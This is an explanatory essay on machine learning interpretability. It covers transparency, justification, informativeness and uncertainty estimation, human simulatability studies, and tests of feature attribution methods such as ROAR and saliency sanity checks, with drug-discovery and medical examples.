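# Four Aspects of Model Interpretability and How Each Is Measured: Transparency, Justification, Informativeness and Uncertainty Estimation

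## What the four aspects are and where the list comes from

Machine learning researchers use "interpretability" to mean whatever allows people to understand a model, judge its output or learn from it. The term has no agreed technical definition, and its meaning often differs between papers. *Drug discovery with explainable artificial intelligence* (Jiménez-Luna, Grisoni and Schneider, 2020), a review written for chemists, divides interpretability into four aspects: transparency, justification, informativeness and uncertainty estimation. The division is useful well beyond chemistry, because the aspects require different measurements and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

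### A model and one of its predictions

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that takes a description of a case and returns an output. The items in the description are called input features. For a molecule, they might be its weight, the number of rings it contains, or the presence of a particular group of atoms. Developers first train the model by running it on many cases for which they already have the correct answer, known as the ground truth. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to those answers. The output for a new case is called a prediction. Developers usually judge a model by holding back some of the known cases from training and checking its predictions against them.

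Suppose a drug company trains a model on molecules that laboratories have tested for mutagenicity, the tendency to cause changes in DNA. A chemist enters a new compound and the model returns 0.87. At face value, that is an 87% chance that the compound is mutagenic, which would be reason enough to redesign or drop it. But the model gives the chemist only that number. If the model is a neural network, it computed the 0.87 through layers of arithmetic, using thousands or even billions of internal numbers that have no obvious chemical meaning. People call such a model a black box. The name is slightly misleading because the company can inspect every one of those numbers, but it can't read them as a reason for the prediction.

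Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the others, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which they produce after training. One common kind scores every atom in the compound by how much it contributed to the prediction of 0.87. This is a local explanation, because it concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model, for instance that it depends mostly on nitrogen-containing groups across all compounds. The two can differ, because a model that generally depends on such groups may have scored this compound highly because of something else.

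### The four definitions

The chemist can now ask four questions about the number. "How did the model get to 0.87?" is a question about transparency, which Jiménez-Luna and colleagues define as knowing how the system reached a particular answer. "Why should I accept it?" is a question about justification, which they describe as "elucidating why the answer provided by the model is acceptable". Justification requires a standard outside the model, which here is laboratory evidence or established chemistry and in other settings might be a person's values. A chemist might accept the prediction because the compound has a nitro group on an aromatic ring, a structure that toxicologists already associate with mutations.

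Informativeness is how well an explanation gives human decision-makers new information they can use. For example, an explanation might show that moving one group of atoms would lower the score, which gives the chemist something to try. The last aspect, uncertainty estimation, measures how reliable a prediction is. The score of 0.87 does not establish this, because nothing in ordinary training guarantees that 87 of every 100 compounds with this score will be mutagenic, and deep neural networks have a reputation for poor uncertainty estimates.

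The review notes that the definition of explainable AI is still under debate, and its published version presents the four aspects as its authors' opinion of what is desirable in drug design. The review does not argue that the list is complete or that the aspects are independent of one another.

Most of the review is a catalogue of methods grouped into families, and for several families it also states which aspects the methods should serve. Instance-based methods work with real or constructed examples. For instance, a counterfactual search looks for an altered compound x′ that stays close to the original x but receives a different prediction. It trades off the two terms in (f − p)² + λL(x′, x), where f is the model's output for x′, p is the output the user wants, L measures how far x′ has moved from x, and λ is a weight. An anchor, another instance-based method, is a rule such as "contains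 an aromatic nitro group", chosen so that compounds satisfying it receive the same prediction with at least a stated probability.

Graph-based methods treat the molecule as a network of atoms linked by bonds and look for the part of the network that the prediction depends on. Self-explaining models have the explanation built in. One design stores representative training examples, called prototypes, and computes its prediction from the distance between the new compound and each prototype. Uncertainty methods include the ensemble, in which developers train the same network several times from different starting points and use the spread of the predictions to estimate uncertainty.

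| Family | What the methods produce | Aspects the authors connect with it | Uses in drug discovery they had found by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | Features whose presence keeps a prediction, or whose change alters it | Transparency, informativeness | None |
| Graph-based | The atoms and bonds that mattered to a prediction | Justification and informativeness, when combined with knowledge of the mechanism | Planning syntheses, predicting reactivity, finding toxic or active substructures |
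| Self-explaining | A prediction and its explanation from one model | Transparency, possibly justification | None |
| Uncertainty methods | An estimate of how reliable a prediction is | Uncertainty estimation | Predicting reactions and molecular activity, choosing which molecules to test next |

These assignments are expectations based on how each method works, and the paper reports no score for how transparent or informative any of the methods turned out to be. No family is assigned all four aspects. The paper found no application in drug discovery for two of the four families. Feature attribution, which scores each input and was the family drug researchers had used most, is missing from the table because the paper never says which aspect it serves.

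One result in the review supports justification but is weak evidence of informativeness. GNNExplainer, a graph-based method, searches for the connected part of a molecule that carries the most information about a model's prediction. Its developers ran it on molecules labelled for their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, and it picked out certain aromatic rings along with amino and nitro groups, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic. The explanation therefore agrees with independent knowledge, but it teaches a chemist who knows the literature nothing new about mutagens. Jiménez-Luna and colleagues ask that explanations be both non-trivial and meaningful to the specialist, and an explanation that only repeats textbook knowledge meets only the second requirement.

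### Where the parts come from

The review cites only one work when it sets out its list, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton searched the machine learning literature for the reasons people wanted interpretable models and the properties that were supposed to make a model interpretable. Lipton started from the observation that papers regularly called models interpretable even though the word had no formal technical meaning.

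The goals that Lipton collected were trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Causality is the hope that associations inside a model will suggest hypotheses scientists can test by experiment. Transferability concerns how a model performs when conditions differ from those of the training data, sometimes because people react to the model. For example, credit applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay.

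Informativeness in the 2020 list comes from Lipton and keeps nearly the same meaning. Lipton compares a model that returns only a prediction to an adviser who names just one conference when a doctoral student asks where to submit a paper. The advice may be excellent, but the student cannot combine it with what he or she already knows. An explanation can supply the missing information without revealing how the model works, as when a diagnostic system points to similar past patients.

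Lipton treats transparency differently, as a property of models rather than one of the goals. He defines it as an understanding of a model's mechanism, which may apply to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm. He contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, though he allows that the distinction is not absolute. The 2020 list therefore combines a property of models with a purpose that people have in using them. Jiménez-Luna and colleagues also use "transparency" to mean knowledge about a particular answer, and they count counterfactual search as contributing to it. Under Lipton's division, a counterfactual would more naturally be a post-hoc explanation, because it shows how the output responds to a change in the input without explaining the mechanism. Two papers that both report "transparency" may thus have tested quite different things.

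Lipton's paper has no heading for justification or uncertainty, but it touches on both. Lipton discusses a proposed European right to explanation for people affected by automated decisions, and asks how anyone could show that such an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing". He suggests that a useful explanation would have to rest on claims that could be proved false and give people a way to contest the decision, which is close to a demand for justification. In discussing trust, he remarks that people may care about which cases a model gets right, as well as how many. Estimating the uncertainty of each prediction is one way to address that concern.

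The distinction between transparency and justification is older and comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a system solves a new problem by retrieving similar past problems and reusing their solutions. Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt proposed five goals for explanations in this field in 2005, and Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt restate them in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*. Transparency is explaining how the system reached an answer, and justification is explaining why the answer is good. Relevance is explaining why a question the system asks the user matters. McSherry (2005), working on product recommendation systems, explained a question's relevance by how well it discriminates between the remaining candidates. Conceptualisation is explaining what the system's terms mean. Learning is teaching the user about the domain, and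 is closely related to informativeness.

The first two goals are worded so much like those in the 2020 list that the two lists seem likely to share a source, although the 2020 list cites only Lipton. The distinction between these goals dates back at least to expert systems of the early 1980s, such as William Swartout's XPLAIN.

Older researchers built a narrower kind of justification than the definition suggests. CREEK, a case-based system that researchers tried out in hospital wards, recognises a situation by matching it to a stored one. For transparency, it displays the links between the two, such as a nurse who takes part in both. For justification, it lets the user ask why two features count as a match. In the worked example, the times 10:02 and 10:40 are 95% similar on a scale from 09:50 to 16:10. This shows how the system calculated the match, but not whether closeness in time is a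 good reason to treat two ward situations alike. A doctor would need grounds from outside the system to judge that.

Kofod-Petersen and colleagues nevertheless think justification is often preferable, because showing the reasoning trace may not be enough and can even be counterproductive. In *myEACBR*, Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen say that transparency is typically for experts and justification for everyone else. That division fits a software engineer looking for a fault, but it fits the chemist less well. The chemist is an expert in molecules but a layperson in neural networks, and has good reason to want both transparency and justification.

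Researchers in this field did much more to define the aspects of explanation than to test them. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake treat transparency and justification as two fundamental goals of explanation and classify sixteen projects on explaining case-based reasoning systems. Only five of those projects had included a study with human subjects.

### From a concept to a test

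Operationalising a concept means turning it into a procedure that yields an observation or a number. Physical fitness, for example, becomes measurable once someone chooses a test such as a timed 1,500-metre run. The time is not fitness itself, and a weightlifting test would rank the same people differently, but people can now record the time and argue about whether it is a good measure.

Accuracy is easy to measure because, as Lipton points out, the common metrics need only a model's predictions and the ground truth. When people ask for interpretability as well, they evidently want something that these metrics do not capture. To measure it, something else has to take the place of the ground truth. It is hard to say what that should be, and the answer differs for each of the four aspects.

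Tests of transparency compare an explanation with the model's own behaviour. If an explanation attributes the 0.87 score to the nitro group, a tester can remove the group from the input and run the model again. If the score doesn't change, the explanation has misdescribed the computation, or at least left out something that can produce the same score on its own. In another test, the chemist reads a description of the model and tries to work out its output for the next compound. Neither test requires knowing whether the compound is actually mutagenic.

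Justification requires that kind of outside knowledge. Testers have to compare the reasons given with experiments, reference works or expert judgement, and they may have to decide whose judgement counts. The result can conflict with the result for transparency. Suppose most of the mutagenic compounds in the training data came from one research programme and shared a harmless structural quirk, which the model learned to detect. An accurate account of this would be transparent, but it would show the chemist that the prediction has no acceptable basis. Conversely, someone can attach a sound chemical rationale to a score that the model computed in an entirely different way, and the rationale may persuade people because the chemistry is right.

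Testing informativeness requires a person, or a stand-in for one, because what counts as new depends on what that person already knew. An explanation that helps a novice may therefore add nothing for a veteran. The natural test is to give some chemists the prediction with the explanation and others the prediction alone, then record whether the first group chooses better compounds.

The test for uncertainty estimation is statistical and needs no explanation of the model's predictions, so even a black box can pass it. The tester gathers many compounds with scores near 0.87, obtains laboratory results for them, and checks whether about 87% are mutagenic. This match between scores and observed frequencies is called calibration, and it has to be judged over many predictions. The chemist's own compound could prove harmless without showing that the model is wrong, because about 13 in every 100 compounds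 with a score of 0.87 should be harmless.

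## Simple models and whether people can predict them

Lipton describes three levels at which a model can be transparent. The most demanding is simulatability, which applies to the whole model. A person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time and without a computer, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability applies to the parts of the model. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on new data, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

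### A model worked by hand

Suppose the chemist's model of mutagenicity were this formula, with numbers invented for the example:

score = −2 + 1.5 × (nitro group) + 0.8 × (number of rings)

The nitro term is 1 if the compound has a nitro group and 0 if it doesn't. A compound with one nitro group and two rings scores −2 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 1.1. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts that score to a probability of 0.75. With a third ring, the score rises to 1.9 and the probability to 0.87. If the chemist removes the nitro group from the two-ring compound, the probability falls to 0.40. This model is a sparse logistic regression, meaning it uses very few features, so anyone can work out its predictions with a pocket calculator.

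With 200 features, the formula keeps the same form, and a chemist could still compute the sum given enough time. But nobody can hold 200 weights in mind, and a single change to the molecule may now alter a dozen features. The individual weights also become harder to interpret, because each depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The nitro group's weight of 1.5 could likewise shrink or change sign. The larger model therefore loses simulatability and some decomposability, but its training procedure is as well understood as before.

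Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A linear model with very many inputs, or a deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Counting parts and steps

The easiest ways to measure simulatability don't require human participants. For a linear model, researchers count the features with non-zero weights. For a decision tree, they can count the decision points in the whole tree or only those on the path used for a single prediction. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 decision points, and a single prediction passes through at most d of them. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) limits its trees to a depth of six, so each tree has at most 63 decision points and each prediction uses at most six. At a depth of 20, the whole tree could have over a million, though a person could still follow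 one case through it.

Developers can also make a model's size part of the training objective. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes algorithms that minimise the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus λ × size, where size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

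Depth and feature counts can't be used to compare a decision tree with a neural network. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues proposed counting the operations a computer performs to make one prediction. In their example, following a decision tree down five levels takes 17 operations, and following it down ten levels takes 32.

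All these counts rest on an assumption about what people can manage. Rudin cites the psychologists' rule of thumb that a person can handle seven items at once, give or take two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) still treats a limit on depth as enough to make a decision tree simulatable. Whether it is enough depends on the people reading the tree, and researchers can test them.

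### Asking people to predict the output

The usual test is forward simulation. Participants see an input, along with the model or an explanation of it, and predict the model's output. The score is how often, or how closely, their predictions match that output.

Slack and colleagues used this test to check their operation count. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried properly. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The researchers trained the models on artificial data, so that outside knowledge wouldn't help, with two to five features. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other models as worksheets with blanks to fill in. They computed one output, then predicted what the model would return if the input changed slightly, without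 a fresh worksheet. Someone guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

More than a third of participants got the logistic regression wrong, even though it had at most five features and came with step-by-step instructions. With the neural network, people did better than chance on the worksheet, but not once the input changed. It seems a person can carry out a model's arithmetic without learning much about how the model behaves.

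The operation count was a better measure of participants' effort than of their success. Participants took longer as the count rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for decision trees, perhaps because the other two models covered a narrower range of counts. Slack and colleagues also cite experiments by Isaac Lage and others, with 900 participants, in which more complicated rule sets slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy.

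In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of seeing inside it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had two features for some participants and eight for others, and within each group some saw the formula while others saw only the output. The two models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

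In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the two-feature formula came closest. That formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, but it happened again in their second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices.

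Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment that the model misprices. It had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two-feature formula values it at $1,516,000, which is far too much because the formula does not account for how odd that combination is. People who could see a formula corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's prediction, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, except when the screen warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect information overload, in which people busy with the coefficients overlook the number of bathrooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, though they did not measure attention directly. Being able to predict a model did not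 help people notice when it was wrong. The clear two-feature model also did not lead people to follow good predictions more closely than the eight-feature black box did, which is relevant to the separate question of whether explanations improve decisions.

Researchers also use forward simulation to test post-hoc explanations of models that nobody could run by hand. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that such a test can go wrong because some explanations give away the output, and because participants can predict an accurate model quite well just by guessing the true answer. They therefore tested participants on different cases from the ones explained, half of which the model got wrong. Participants predicted the model's outputs on these cases before and after studying explanations, so any gain should come from the explanations. Hase and Bansal also added a counterfactual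 test, in which participants see the model's output for one case and predict its output for an altered version.

The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who made 2,166 predictions about neural networks. The networks' two tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative and people by whether they earned more than $50,000. LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to a network's behaviour around one case, raised participants' accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 20), from about 71%. Explanations based on prototypes raised their accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63%. No method clearly helped with the film reviews, and neither did a combination of four methods.

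Some of these gains may be due to chance. The paper reports twenty such comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty would seem significant even if no explanation worked. The intervals are also wide, so the study may have been too small to detect some benefits. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would answer correctly after seeing it.

Ratings and performance did agree in a small recent study. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) had 25 people, from novices to experts, read plots of models in which a feature's effect can depend on a condition. They answered 83% of the warm-up questions correctly, scored higher with these plots than with the comparison model, and found these plots easier to use. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), another human study, treats forward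 simulation as a minimum requirement, so an explanation fails if it doesn't let people predict what the AI will do in a controlled setting, but passing doesn't guarantee that people and the AI will work well together.

Tests with human participants are slow, so some researchers now use language models as the participants, including in tests of whether a language model's own explanations make it predictable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these participants can make predictions from the input without using the explanation, so a high score may not show that the explanation helped.

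### What a readable model showed about pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project in the United States. It trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying.

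The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who survived only because they had been admitted. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what similar problems the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead.

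Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalised additive model, which replaces each fixed weight in a formula like the chemist's with a curve, such as one showing how risk changes with age. The model adds up the values from these curves, along with terms for ten pairs of features, and converts the total into a probability. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and this time the effect was visible on a graph. A doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph.

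The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care was again the cause, but did not confirm it. These terms are better evidence for the model's readability than the asthma term is, because the team already knew about asthma. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed any of this, since the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Even with the graphs, someone had to know enough medicine to see that the asthma term was absurd.

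Being readable did not make the additive model less accurate here. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it almost exactly matched the best black box. But the additive model for this task had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers did not try to examine all of them. They explained predictions for individual patients by listing the terms that added most to each patient's risk.

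### Whether to allow only readable models

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models from the start. She says that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful features, and she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

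Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanations match the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% are wrong. She therefore suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a model anyone can copy.

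Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. A reader can inspect every step of a huge decision tree, but the tree as a whole may still be overwhelming. Even a small tree assumes that the reader knows how trees work and what the features mean. They cite a study in which people looking at a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, though it isn't always. A patient or defendant affected by a model may therefore be unable to understand it even if its engineers can.

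The sharp line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is also open to question. Software can compare two neighbouring end points of a large tree and report which change in the input would move a case from one to the other. This explanation is produced after training, but it is true of the model because it comes directly from the model's structure. Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations doesn't apply here, because it concerns explanations that approximate the model.

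The apartment experiments support Sokol and Vogt, since the people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output. But a court choosing between COMPAS and three equally accurate rules still has good reason to follow Rudin's proposal and prefer the rules, which a defence lawyer can check by hand. The proposal is harder to apply to the readmission model, because each of its thousands of terms is readable but there are too many for anyone to review.

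Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, adds that some facts about even a small model cannot be read from its formula. Very different datasets can produce the same fitted line, so the line does not show which training cases shaped it. The chemist can read every number in the mutagenicity formula and still not know which compounds are responsible for the 1.5.

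## Which inputs a prediction depended on, and how such claims are tested

When a model has no readable weights, like the 1.5 for the nitro group, researchers use feature attribution, which scores each input by how much the prediction depended on it. Chemists often see these scores as a drawing of the molecule with its atoms coloured from red to blue. The drawing can look convincing even when it doesn't match what the model computed, so researchers have also had to develop tests of attributions.

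### Three ways to compute the scores

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. For a compound with a nitro group and six rings, the hand-worked formula from the previous section returns a probability of 0.99. Without the rings, the probability would be 0.38, but the gradient for the number of rings is only about 0.01 per ring, which makes them look unimportant. The gradient is small because the probability is already close to 1 and has little room to rise, a problem known as saturation.

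Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of every feature, and moving in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With no rings and no nitro group as the baseline, the formula gives a probability of 0.12. Integrated gradients assigns 0.66 to the rings and 0.21 to the nitro group, which add up to 0.87, the difference between 0.99 and 0.12. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps. The choice of baseline can greatly affect the scores. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image, so every black pixel scores zero even if the model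 relies on it.

Perturbation methods change or remove part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. They are slow when there are many features, and Jiménez-Luna and colleagues warn that the result depends strongly on how many features change together. Suppose a model returns 0.10 with neither of two features, 0.50 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both. Starting from the full input, removing A lowers the output by 0.60 and removing B lowers it by 0.30. These drops add up to 0.90, but removing both features lowers the output by only 0.70. The sums differ because the two features reinforce each other, and removing them one at a time counts that reinforcement twice.

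The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A receives 0.50 and B receives 0.20, which add up to the 0.70 difference. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. If the model always requires a value for A, a common way to calculate its output "without A" is to fill in values from other cases.

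Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. It reports the linear model's coefficients as the attribution. SHAP also produces a linear formula, but with Shapley values as the coefficients. In the example, the formula is 0.10 + 0.50 × A + 0.20 × B, where A and B are 1 if present and 0 if absent. The formula matches the model when both features are present or both are absent, but it gives 0.60 for A alone, where the model returns 0.50. The settings for these methods vary between studies. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, uses 50 steps for integrated gradients, 200 background cases for SHAP and 1,000 altered copies for LIME.

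A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs without working in the same way. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats agreement between the two sets of outputs as only a narrow form of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Faithfulness also matters legally. American lenders who refuse an application must state their principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the law requires those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

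### Deleting the inputs

One easy check is whether the scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. The check also can't detect whether the change was divided wrongly among the inputs, since 0.10 for the rings and 0.77 for the nitro group would also add up to 0.87.

A deletion test is more demanding. The tester removes the highest-scoring feature, runs the model, and repeats with the next feature until none are left. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. In the two-feature example, deleting A first takes the output from 0.80 to 0.20 and then 0.10, while deleting B first takes it from 0.80 to 0.50 and then 0.10. The result is summarised by plotting the output against the number of features removed and measuring the area under the curve, where smaller is better.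 An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features first, so a larger area is better. Researchers who work with text often use a shorter version, removing only the top few words to see how far the output falls (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those words to see whether the output stays about the same (sufficiency). Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

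A deletion test can mislead when two features carry the same information, because removing only one of them may not change the prediction. A more basic objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike any in the training data. A photograph full of grey holes may disrupt a model's prediction whatever the holes covered, and a molecule with a missing atom may be chemically impossible.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this objection is. They used a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53% accuracy. Most of the information needed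 for the task was still in the images, so the original network had failed largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every image, and the tester replaces a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, then trains a new network from scratch. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition.

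Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, although without retraining they had appeared to work. Guided backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both make 15 noisy copies of the image, compute an attribution for each, and combine the results.

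Retraining means that the test is run on a different model from the one that produced the attributions, and the new model can learn from information that the original ignored. Redundancy also remains a problem, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised workshop version, 2026) identifies a more serious flaw. Suppose the correct label always equals the first of two inputs. An attribution that ranks the first input highest regardless of the model gets a perfect ROAR score, because removing that input removes all information about the label. ROAR therefore rewards attributions for identifying inputs that are informative in the data, even if the model did not use them.

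They found the same problem with real images. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. When half of each image in a set of bird photographs was removed, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were randomly scattered, but only 28% if they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither pattern used information from the model. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show similar content, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may have come from the shape of their maps. Map shape may also have contributed to the poor results for integrated gradients.

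### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones.

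The maps from guided backpropagation did not change even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and uses no trained model. The maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. With integrated gradients, the scores no longer agreed with the original map when the researchers included positive and negative signs in the comparison, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned. People who judge these maps by eye could easily mistake the outline for evidence about the network.

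Passing this test proves little. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that used the weights only to generate random scores would pass, because new weights would produce new scores.

Failing this test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed, as did plain gradients. The original images may have made the test too hard to interpret, because a good map and an edge detector both outline an object that is alone in the picture.

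### Planting the right answer

None of these tests compares an attribution with a known correct answer, and for ordinary data there usually isn't one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognises birds partly by their background. An outline of the bird would be the wrong explanation for that model, however sensible it looked. For the same reason, agreement with an expert's markings shows that an attribution is plausible but not that it is faithful.

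Experimenters can set which inputs a model's predictions should depend on by choosing a rule, labelling data with it, and training the model on those labels. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) did this in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, with real molecules from Zinc, a public database. They wrote sixteen rules about which chemical groups a molecule must contain or lack, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine". Each rule used up to four groups from a set of ten. Molecules that satisfied a rule were labelled as binding to an imaginary protein. To keep the networks from learning shortcuts, the researchers balanced the data, with 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent groups. They held back about 10% for testing.

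They trained two kinds of graph neural network on each rule, a graph convolution network and a message passing network, and computed attributions with integrated gradients. The baseline was an empty molecule with every feature set to zero. They included it in the training data, labelled as binding half the time, so that the networks would predict a neutral 0.5 for it.

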